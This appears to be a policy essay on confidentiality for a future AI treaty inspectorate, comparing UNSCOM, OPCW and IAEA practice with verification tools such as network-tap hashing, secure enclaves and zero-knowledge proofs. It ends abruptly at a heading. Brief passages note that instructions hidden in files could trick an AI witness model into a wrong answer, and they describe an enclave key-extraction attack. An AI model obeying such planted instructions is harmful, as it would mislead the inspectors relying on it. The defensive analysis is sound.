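The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission needed specialists immediately, but the United Nations employed almost none, so governments lent most of them and continued to pay their salaries. The commission later used equipment and analysts from the United States and other countries to intercept the communications of Iraqi security units that it suspected of hiding weapons. Some of these units also protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepts collected to find weapons could also help to locate him.

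In January 1999, weeks after American and British air strikes, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the commission's eavesdropping to gather information for undermining the Iraqi government. Both relied heavily on unnamed officials. In March, Barton Gellman wrote in the *Washington Post* that American agencies had placed their own people and equipment in the inspection teams and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for three years without the commission's knowledge.

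Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied that it had spied for anyone and said it had accepted help only for disarmament. The US State Department denied that the United States had used the commission to try to bring down the government in Baghdad, but American officials acknowledged helping the commission collect intelligence. A spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said the United Nations had no evidence for the allegations.

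The purpose of the eavesdropping remains disputed, but the allegations were hard to dismiss because the commission used technicians on loan from governments. A technician on loan might promise the commission secrecy, but the technician's own government set the salary, decided promotions and could prosecute disobedience. If Gellman's account is right, stronger secrecy pledges from the commission's other staff would not have prevented the eavesdropping, because they did not know about the equipment. The inspectors left Iraq before the air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

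In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were to be international civil servants, barred by the UN Charter from taking instructions from governments. The UN hired them and paid them with money from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection findings in return. Iraq accused these inspectors of spying too, but produced no evidence comparable to that against UNSCOM. The arrangement was tested only briefly, because the inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. Blix also had more than two and a half years to recruit and train them while Iraq kept them out. An AI inspectorate set up in an emergency would not have that long, and would be tempted to borrow people from national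 AI institutes.

Arms control agreements most often use government staff as inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. States used their own inspectors in 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two states, and in 53% of those with more parties. International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, in which one state questions another's compliance. That sample is small, and the data count treaty provisions, not inspections carried out. But the pattern makes sense, because a state can more easily dismiss an accusation if the accuser also employs the inspector.

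When two states inspect each other, neither expects the other's inspectors to keep secrets from their own government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe thirty Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory under a 1987 treaty and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side knew that the other's inspectors reported home, so it could protect its secrets only by limiting what they saw. Chennery and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for early AI agreements, with governments overseeing AI companies directly while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. This may be faster, but a Chinese developer would be little reassured that an American official inspecting its data centre had signed a secrecy agreement with the US government.

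The chemical treaty does admit one kind of government representative: a state that demands a challenge inspection may ask to send an observer, and the inspected state may agree to give the observer access. The OPCW policy makes the requesting state fully responsible for the observer's conduct. If the observer breaks confidentiality, that state must have effective legal remedies and penalties available, comparable to those for its own officials. An AI body that borrowed government experts could apply the same rule and hold the state that sent them accountable for a leak. The policy also counts consultants and other contracted personnel as staff, which matters for a body that might hire outside engineers for a few weeks at a time.

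### Hiring from the industry under inspection

AI inspectors would earn far less than AI engineers. Professional staff normally stay at the OPCW for at most seven years. In that time, an inspector on $130,000 a year, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give, would earn $910,000. A senior AI engineer on $500,000 to $3 million a year would earn $3.5 million to $21 million. The gap is narrower after tax because international officials usually pay no national income tax. An engineer taxed at 40% would keep $2.1 million to $12.6 million.

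Some people will accept the lower pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on public-sector salaries. But an international inspectorate with a seven-year limit on service would return such people to the job market, where the companies they had inspected would be the obvious employers. A company could wait for an inspector's contract to end and make a generous offer instead of paying a bribe, and an inspector in the sixth year might already be thinking about that offer.

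The limit also increases the number of people who know secrets. An inspectorate of 100 in which everyone stays for seven years loses about 14 people a year, so after 20 years it has about 286 former inspectors. If everyone stayed for 20 years, it would have only 100. Each of them would have seen more, but much of what they had seen would be old by the time they left.

**Cooling-off periods.** One remedy is to make inspectors wait before joining a company they have inspected. The conduct rules in the OPCW's staff regulations contain no such waiting period. If the estimate of 6 to 24 months for a cycle of AI capabilities is right, a two-year wait would make most of what an inspector remembers less useful to a rival. Few engineers could afford two years without work, so the body would probably have to pay them. If inspectors serve for seven years, paying them for two more would add 29% to the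 payroll, or about $3.7 million a year for 100 inspectors on salaries of $130,000. If they serve for 20 years, it would add only 10%.

The waiting period would be hard to enforce. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar a person from working for a competitor, and it is unclear how its courts would treat an agreement with an international organisation. A safer approach would be for the treaty to restrict companies, by requiring each member state to forbid its developers from hiring former inspectors during the waiting period. Developers in states outside the treaty could still make offers. The wait would also deter some good candidates, who would fear that two years away from the work would make them less employable.

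The OPCW's conflict-of-interest rules have a gap that would matter more in AI. Staff may not hold a financial interest in a business if their position would let them promote that business or gain from it. They must also disclose any financial interest in a company they deal with officially, but under the disclosure rule, owning shares does not count unless the holding gives substantial control. An engineer who leaves an AI developer with $2 million of its shares would not have that control and might not have to report them, even though a finding against the developer or its main competitor could change what the shares are worth.

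An AI body could require new inspectors to sell such shares. That may be impossible at short notice if the company is privately owned, and the engineer could lose a lot of money by selling early. The body could instead bar inspectors from inspecting their former employers. If six developers did nearly all the work that the treaty covers, barring an inspector from one former employer would leave five to inspect, but also barring the inspector from that employer's direct competitors could leave none.

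OPCW staff must also tell the Director-General promptly if a government or anyone else outside the organisation tries to induce them to be disloyal. A conversation about a future job might not count as such an attempt. An AI body could require inspectors to report any job conversation with a company they inspect, and could withdraw their access to that company's files that day. This would require little more than reassigning some work, but an inspector who wants the job has a reason not to report the conversation.

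Higher pay would help with recruitment and make later offers less tempting. The OPCW ties its salaries to levels set by the United Nations, so an AI body would need a separate scale. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million at the top of the present range. Governments could afford this, but the inspectors would earn more than the head of almost any international organisation, and still a sixth of what the best-paid engineers earn.

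The body could defer some of the pay increase. It might set aside $50,000 for each year of service and pay it two years after the inspector leaves, if the inspector has respected the waiting period and no breach has come to light. Seven years of service would add up to $350,000, which is less than a senior engineer earns in a year. That would not stop someone determined to sell a secret, but it would give ordinary leavers a reason to follow the rules without anyone having to go to court.

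**Longer careers** would reduce the number of leavers and the cost of paying them to wait. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the seven-year limit already drives experienced people out of the OPCW. The organisation has loosened it twice. In 2023, member states let the Director-General extend the service of up to 10 staff members, one year at a time, for up to three years. The second change allowed former staff to return for another seven-year term, with no more than 20 such posts filled at any time (OPCW, 2025). They should normally have been away for at least three years, although the Director-General can waive this. The Executive Council will review the arrangement in 2027.

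The states kept the general limit and reaffirmed that the OPCW is not a career organisation. Turnover creates vacancies that help governments spread posts more widely among nationalities, a goal the 2025 decision repeatedly stresses. For an AI inspectorate, turnover also brings in people who have recently built the systems they inspect. Rehiring former inspectors is less attractive for an AI inspectorate than for a chemical weapons one, because someone who returns after three years may have spent them at an AI developer and acquired shares in the company or loyalty to it.

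An AI body could instead divide the work between a small permanent staff and engineers on contracts of two or three years. The permanent staff would handle the most sensitive site visits and the files that compare companies. The engineers would design tests and see only the material for one task. The permanent staff would need regular technical training to keep up, while the engineers would need only a short waiting period because they would have seen so little.

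## Limiting what inspectors see, record and carry away

Inspectors cannot leak what they have not seen, so limits on access are more dependable than staff promises, which are hard to enforce once someone has left for a better-paid job. But a cover that hides a trade secret can also hide a violation. Chemical inspectors use escorts, covers and negotiated routes to protect secrets while still checking for violations, and nuclear scientists have built instruments that show only a yes-or-no result. For AI, researchers are developing ways to check a developer's records without any outsider reading them, but by late 2026 none was ready for a treaty between rival states.

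### Managed access at a chemical plant

The chemical weapons treaty describes managed access most fully for challenge inspections. These take place at short notice, for example when one member state accuses another of making nerve agent at a pesticide plant.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state may check the team's equipment at the airport and exclude anything that does not match the approved description. At the plant, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, and the state points out equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The team then plans where it wants to go, and the two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may enter each building, what they may do there and which tasks the site's staff will perform for them. Inspectors never operate the plant themselves, so if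 they want to see a pump running, they ask someone who works there to start it.

Inspectors begin with the least intrusive procedure that might settle the matter. They might test air and soil at the perimeter, then look into a building from its doorway and walk through it only if doubts remain. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state remove papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and turn off displays before inspectors enter. For a sensitive building, the state may ask the team to choose a certain number of rooms to inspect instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

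In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has withheld is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, from the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, applies the same idea to armoured vehicles. If a state claims that a vehicle merely looks like a troop carrier, inspectors may look through its open doors or hatches to confirm that it has no room for an infantry squad. The state may still cover sensitive equipment inside.

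Inspectors may also interview plant staff in the presence of a state representative, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists that the question is relevant, the team puts it in writing. The team can record any refusal to answer in its report.

Site staff take the photographs that inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. They normally take the samples too, while the inspectors watch. The state can restrict the analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The OPCW's portable instruments can run in a mode that displays only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so a secret catalyst in the same sample does not show up. If a sample has to go to an outside laboratory, OPCW policy requires the laboratory to enter into a secrecy agreement. The state later receives notice that the laboratory has destroyed or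 returned the sample.

The policy also covers what the team takes home. Photographs and plans that are useful only for inspecting that plant can be locked up there. The team gives the state a list and copies of the material it has gathered. Anything not in this set is presumed irrelevant, and the team must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. Dust can carry information, so inspectors may have to clean their instruments, change clothes or leave personal belongings outside a room. An instrument that still holds secret information can be sent to headquarters under joint seal for cleaning or, as a last resort, left at the plant.

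The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, but the state cannot veto those facts. If the inspectors still consider something relevant after full consultation, the state may not keep it out of their preliminary findings.

These rules have been tested more in exercises than by real accusations, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Some evidence from practice comes from a nuclear dispute in 2004, when Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, citing trade secrets. After months of negotiation, the agency accepted a view of the pipes and valves around the machines. This compromise was possible because inspectors could use the pipes to measure how much uranium went in and came out, which was most of what the agency needed to know, without seeing the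 design that Brazil wanted to keep secret.

### Instruments that show only yes or no

An inspector who has to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead could measure its radiation, but a detailed gamma-ray spectrum would also reveal what the warhead contains and something of its design. An information barrier prevents the inspector from seeing the measurement. A detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded case, the computer compares the reading with agreed criteria, and the case shows a green or red light.

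The criteria may be attributes, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, or a template, which is a stored reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on AI verification that borrows from this research, describes two such systems. CIVET analyses the detector's data with jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect fully. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

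The host has reason to fear that the inspection device hides a transmitter, and the inspector has reason to fear that it shows green whatever is inside the container. They can design the device together and build several copies, so that the inspector can pick one to use and another to take apart. This becomes much harder as the electronics become more complex. The draft cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities, despite three decades of work by arms control researchers.

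In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without measuring its secret design. The host privately loads a set of detectors with the negative of the neutron image that a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead then bring every detector to about the same count, while a fake leaves an uneven pattern. The inspector decides at random which loaded detectors to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under test, so the host cannot tailor the loading to a fake.

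American, Russian, British and Norwegian teams have built information barriers, but no treaty has yet relied on one to authenticate warheads. Even a barrier that answers only yes or no reveals something. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten questions about the mass of plutonium would narrow it to one part in 1,024 of the original range. The two sides therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

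### Committing to logs and opening samples

An AI treaty might require developers to report large training runs and use only approved models. An inspector would then need to check whether a data centre's computers did the work recorded in its logs, but those logs contain customers' prompts and details of the developer's methods.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one character produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file that produces the same string. A developer can therefore commit itself to a log's contents without revealing them by giving the inspector the log's hash. If the developer later shows the inspector the log, the inspector can compute the hash again and check whether anything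 has changed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving inspectors only hashes of all the information that enters or leaves a data centre, while the developer stores the information itself. Glass splitters copy the light in the fibre cables, and devices called network taps hash the traffic. The inspector can later challenge some of the hashes, and the developer must then supply the matching traffic for a confidential check. In the working draft, this check takes place inside the data centre, so the stored copy never leaves, even in encrypted form.

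The developer must commit to a set of records before anyone knows which ones the inspector will open. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which concerns secret test questions for AI models, describes how the data's owner could cheat by backdating a commitment after learning the draw, or by registering several versions under one name and presenting the best. The proposed defence combines a source of random numbers that no single party controls with several independent servers that record when each commitment arrived. An inspection body would need a similar arrangement to protect the developer as well, because an inspector who could choose the sample could pick the most valuable files.

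If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the inspector opens *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the records in an archive are in violation, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% are, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These numbers barely depend on the size of the archive, so almost all of the records in a very large archive can stay closed. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample.

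Hashes can reveal a little about the records they hide. If a record is a chip count below 100,000, anyone can hash every possible number and see which one matches, so the developer should add a long random string to short records before hashing them. The number and timing of the hashes may also show how busy the site is. The developer reveals more when it opens a sample of the records. For example, *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing random intervals of a training run, provides no data privacy during disputes. Hashing reduces how much the developer has to open, but the opened records need separate protection.

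Much of the technology already exists. Stock exchanges use network taps to keep records for regulators, and engineers know how to build fast hashing hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The complete system still needs to be tested by people trying hard to defeat it.

### Re-running sampled work

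The simplest way to check an opened sample is to rerun the computation. Given the same model, prompt and settings, a computer should produce the same output, and a mismatch suggests the log is false. The developer must supply the sampled traffic, its own account of what the traffic was for, and the model's weights. If all is well, the inspector learns only which samples passed.

This needs a computer that both sides trust with the developer's most valuable secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a data centre that all parties accept as secure, and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The working draft tries to do without a jointly trusted machine. It places at least three small clusters of computers in sealed enclosures at the site, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspectors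 and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and run the same calculation. A result leaves only if they all agree, and splitters on the outgoing cable let both sides see everything sent through it. The developer also receives and resends the signal with its own equipment, to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. The installation might fit in three server racks.

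A machine rigged to give a wrong answer can block the result, which sends one bit of information to whoever is waiting for it. This leak is small but hard to prevent, so the draft recommends an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the machines exceed it. The limit has to be strict because the inspectors' own machine handles weights and customer data, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

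Exact repetition is also difficult. AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and can eventually change a word in the output. To solve this, the draft would have the developer record details such as the software version, the arrangement of the chips and the number of requests processed together. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes these problems when a model is answering requests.

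Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on the one before. A critic of the draft conceded that exact repetition was less of a burden than expected for answering requests, but not for training. The draft's author suggests checking the use of models first and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

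### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that hides code and data from the rest of the computer, and even from the computer's owner. The developer could load a model's weights into one, and the inspector could load a secret safety test, without either seeing the other's material. The chip then uses a key controlled by the manufacturer to sign an attestation that includes a hash of the software it is running. The inspector learns that the approved software ran and what score the model got.

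Both sides have to approve the test software, including how much it may output. Otherwise someone could write a test that copies pieces of the weights into its list of scores.

Enclaves are already on sale, unlike the sealed room with three clusters, but they are too small for the most important cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that they suit limited checks on a single AI chip better than whole frontier training runs. The report highlights NVIDIA's H100 because its enclave is on the AI chip itself. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1,000-gigabyte model would need 13 of them just to store its weights. According to the workshop report, current enclaves are generally impractical for training or running the largest models.

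Enclaves also require trust in the manufacturer, which is awkward if an American company makes the chip and a Chinese laboratory has to rely on it. The inspected party also has physical access to the chip, which sits in its own building. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data between a processor and its memory and extract attestation keys from Intel's enclaves. With a stolen key, a developer could forge the evidence the inspector relies on. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident cases would make this harder, but they would bring back some of the physical intrusion that enclaves were meant to avoid.

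### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer first commits to its model's weights with a hash. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights turned a certain input into a certain output. The inspector checks the proof to confirm the claim, and the weights never reach the inspector's machines.

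Many of these systems translate the calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the developer has cheated anywhere, its polynomial will differ from the correct one at almost every point, so checking one point chosen at random from an enormous number will almost certainly reveal the cheating. Further cryptography hides the values.

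The proof still reveals some information about the model. Standard systems require its architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, to be public, but developers often keep this secret. Researchers have hidden the architecture for one family of neural networks, revealing only the model's approximate scale, but today's leading language models belong to a different family.

The main obstacle is computing time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). The same chip can run the pass itself in less than a second.

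Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. The draft gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips did nothing but produce proofs, they could cover about 11,000 of those requests. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rule. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation, if the amount needed keeps growing as slowly as it has for smaller models.

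In a fleet of that size, a limit of 0.028% would still allow nearly 4.8 million violations a day. That may be good enough for a rule against running an unapproved model on a large scale, but it would be useless against a handful of requests for help with a weapon. The proof also cannot show what a request was for, since it only establishes which model produced the answer. The workshop report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, so they were still a research goal in 2026.

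### Why a slow channel protects weights but not ideas

All these methods still need a channel that carries information out of the site, even if it carries only verdicts. The size of the secret determines how narrow that channel must be.

Model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. If the channel can carry no more than one megabyte (10^6 bytes) a day, copying the weights takes

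10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 days,

or some 2,700 years. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the time. Even a hundred undetected channels of the same size would need 27 years, by which time the model would have little commercial value.

This protection is lost if someone can leave with a storage device, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte of data. An AI inspection body would have to keep its inspectors' phones and laptops out of the server halls, and should let the developer check any approved instrument on the way out.

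An algorithmic insight might take three kilobytes, or about 500 words, to write down. The channel that would need 2,700 years to send the weights could send it in just over four minutes. A slower channel could help against a dishonest machine, since sending three kilobytes at one yes or no a day would take about 66 years. But a person who has understood the idea can remember it, so the only reliable protection is not to show it to them.

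The working draft shows why the purpose of a limit matters. It aims to keep hidden channels from a data centre's main servers below kilobits per second, mostly to stop the developer from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. At one kilobit a second, copying the trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years but copying the insight would take 24 seconds, so a body that adopted this limit as its confidentiality rule would protect the weights and very little else.

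Counting chips is fairly safe for confidentiality if the screens are off, because a person standing beside a server learns almost nothing about what it is calculating. Reading code and talking to engineers are much more likely to expose secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's interview rules would help with the conversations, since a state representative could object before an engineer answered an irrelevant question about a training method.

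Another AI model could do some of the inspectors' reading. The draft describes Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model examines private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. The operators can delete the model's record of the files, which they cannot do with an inspector's memory. Each answer carries at most two bits, but 12,000 answers could in principle convey a three-kilobyte secret, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions. Hidden instructions in the files might also trick the model into giving a wrong answer.

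### Whether access limits help cheats

A state that is allowed to cover equipment during an inspection can use that right to hide evidence. Under the chemical treaty's rules for challenge inspections, the state can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors watch the exits during this time, but they may not search people or personal cars that leave. These rules are tolerable for chemical weapons because production equipment is bulky and traces of nerve agent are hard to remove completely. Evidence of AI violations could be easier to remove, since a developer could delete a log in minutes and an employee could take home a forbidden model on a pocket-sized drive.

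Continuous recording is a partial answer. If network taps have been sending hashes of the developer's traffic to the inspectors for months, the developer can keep the traffic itself private but must be able to produce any record the inspectors ask for. If it had deleted or rewritten that record, it would fail the challenge.

Random selection also makes partial access more effective than it sounds. Suppose a data centre has 60 halls, three of which are doing forbidden work that an inspector would recognise. If inspectors choose ten halls at random, they have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the three. After four such visits, each with a new random selection, the chance is 89% if the developer does not move the work. Inspectors who opened all 60 halls would find the forbidden work on the first visit, but they would see six times as much of the site as on a ten-hall visit.

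Inspectors may not need certainty. The draft uses a model of deterrence in which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 43% chance of detection, a penalty 2.4 times the gain would be enough, if governments imposed it. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking and planning. This argument is persuasive for violations that have to be large to matter, but much less so if one secret training run could give a state a decisive lead.

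False alarms are a serious weakness in this argument. Under the draft, automated checks would run on millions of workloads a day. If one check in a thousand wrongly raised an alarm, a million checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and ten real violations would be easy to lose among them. A developer that cheated could also blame the alarm on a software fault. Rerunning a suspicious sample would remove random errors, but it would not settle honest disagreements about whether a prompt served a forbidden purpose. The parties would have to agree in advance which further records the developer must open after a repeated alarm. That would follow the chemical inspectors' practice of starting with the mildest step, and a developer with a clean record would reveal the least.

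None of these checks would find a data centre that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, because a hidden building may be difficult to detect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation. The human layers depend more on the confidentiality of the people involved, since an interviewer or a whistleblower may know the kind of idea that a hash would have hidden.

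Physical access can also replace some of the missing technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. A shutdown verified this way would be very expensive for developers but reveal few of their secrets, since an inspector can confirm that a hall is idle by reading its power meter. Inspectors would come under pressure to see more when the data centres started up again and they had to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

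## Deciding what governments and the public are told

Once inspectors reach a finding, the inspection body must decide whom to tell and in how much detail. It tells the inspected party the most, other member states less, and the public very little. The OPCW and the IAEA set different limits on what each group is told. Neither can fully enforce its limits, because a document sent to dozens of governments may reach a journalist the same day.

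### What the inspected party learns

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state see the results early. Inspectors must give it their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing, and they prepare a final report within ten days. The state can add comments, which stay attached to the report when it goes to the Director-General. After a challenge inspection, the state also sees a draft and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat decides whether to make these changes, and makes them where it can.

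The IAEA must tell a state with an INFCIRC/153 agreement the results of its inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. The agreement does not oblige the agency to hand over all the evidence, some of which may come from another government's intelligence service. Iran objected to this in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), its reply to an agency report of 31 May 2025. Iran said the report made claims the agency had never raised before and gave no documents to support them, including a claim about explosively driven neutron sources, which can help start a nuclear explosion. Iran also complained that much of the evidence came from Israel and called some of it forged.

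An accused state can hardly rebut a document it has not seen, but a government may stop supplying photographs if they end up with the accused state, which might work out from the angle who took them. An AI inspection body would have the same problem with a tip from an engineer or a rival government. It could tell the developer the substance of the claim, such as the building, the month and the suspected training run, and withhold the original document.

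### What other governments learn

The OPCW routinely shares declarations and general reports with every member state, and each also receives the final report of a challenge inspection. Staff may not pass anything to a government outside these official channels. The OPCW annex also requires the Secretariat, as far as effective verification allows, to handle and store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from.

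Under INFCIRC/153, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the IAEA may give its Board of Governors specific information about a state only as far as its safeguards work requires. The rule gives other member states no right to that information.

When there is a dispute, governments can learn much more. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, including its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels. One of these, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), went to the UN Security Council as well as the Board. It put the stockpile at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade.

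### How the OPCW releases information

For the OPCW, "release" means disclosure outside the organisation and the parts of member governments that deal with the treaty. A declaration sent to more than 190 governments has therefore not been released until someone outside that group, such as a university, receives even one page of it.

The Director-General can publish information alone only if it is not confidential and falls into one of three categories:

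- general information about how the treaty is working, with nothing specific to any state and nothing about inspections under way or planned in one;
- facts about the organisation itself, apart from security and staff matters;
- unclassified information about a state that has asked for its publication or agreed to it.

Other requests for publication go to the Executive Council or to the Conference, which includes all member states. The same rules apply to staff contacts with the media, including interviews.

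Releasing confidential information takes more steps. Suppose the Executive Council wants to bring a case before the UN Security Council, and the evidence includes a confidential inspection report. The Director-General drafts a proposal that explains why the information is confidential and how sensitive it is. Where possible, the Secretariat turns the material into a less sensitive form, leaving out whatever the recipient does not need, and then reclassifies or declassifies the new version. For instance, it might replace a process diagram with one sentence confirming that the plant could make a certain nerve agent.

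The Director-General must also seek written consent from the state that supplied the information or that the information is about, and confirm that the recipient can protect it. The Executive Council or the Conference then decides whether the recipient has a clear need to know and whether the release serves the treaty. It can attach conditions, such as showing officials a document on a screen during a meeting without giving them a copy, or requiring them to destroy their copies after a fixed period.

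If the state concerned expressly consents, the release can go ahead without further consultation. The OPCW policy is less clear about what happens if the state refuses, because one paragraph requires the Director-General to obtain written consent, while another leaves any release without consent to the Council or the Conference. A state may not use its refusal to avoid its treaty obligations, but the policy does not specify who decides whether a refusal does this, though presumably the Council or the Conference would. The Council has 41 members and needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, so 14 members could block a decision.

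An AI inspection body that copied these rules would find it hard to report its results. Its head could not decide alone to announce that inspectors had visited a named country and found a violation. Publishing only with the inspected state's consent would also skew the public record, because states with clean results would agree and the others would refuse. Readers would soon take unpublished results as a sign of guilt, which would be unfair to a compliant state that was protecting a military data centre.

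### The Salisbury laboratory findings

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and asked the OPCW to help identify the substance. The OPCW sent samples to four outside laboratories and kept their names secret. On 12 April it gave Britain a classified report, which it also sent to all other member states at Britain's request. It published only a short summary, which confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name it.

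Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, named one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. He claimed to have confidential findings from it, as PBS reported in *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. He said they showed that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by the United States and some of its allies. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Russia asked the OPCW why its report had left this out.

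A spokesman for the laboratory, quoted in The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, said its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. On 18 April Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the Executive Council that the OPCW's own laboratory had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample, which is used to check the quality of laboratories' work. Two laboratories had found the ingredient, which had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Üzümcü added that the classified report reflected this result, which contradicts Lavrov's account of the report.

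Üzümcü's explanation is convincing, since a real result from a control sample could easily look like a suppressed finding. But it came four days after Lavrov's claim, and nobody outside the organisation could check it against the laboratory's data. In the same speech (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018), Üzümcü said that the Secretariat would not respond publicly to criticism from governments. The Secretariat also does not share full laboratory reports with member states, because they might reveal which laboratories did the work. The OPCW could have explained its use of control samples from the start without identifying any laboratory, which would have made Lavrov's claim easier to answer.

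### The attempt to hack the OPCW

On 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch military intelligence broke up an operation by four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, from a press conference that year, sets out the evidence. The officers had parked a hired Citroën beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wifi networks and capturing users' log-in details. The equipment was running when the Dutch intervened, and its antenna was hidden under a jacket. One officer still had a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow to the airport.

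Lavrov later called the trip routine, which is hard to reconcile with the contents of the car. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops had been used to research the Spiez laboratory. But this operation does not explain how Lavrov learned about the laboratory's work, because the Dutch stopped it before it reached the OPCW's systems and before the officers could travel to Switzerland. The laboratory's name may have been easier to find, because The Trench notes that the Swiss foreign ministry had all but identified it in March.

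A stolen password could also put an innocent member of staff under suspicion, because an access log shows which account opened a file but not who was using it. An AI inspection body should require a physical security key as well as a password, and keep its most sensitive files off any network that someone outside the building could reach.

### How IAEA reports reach the press

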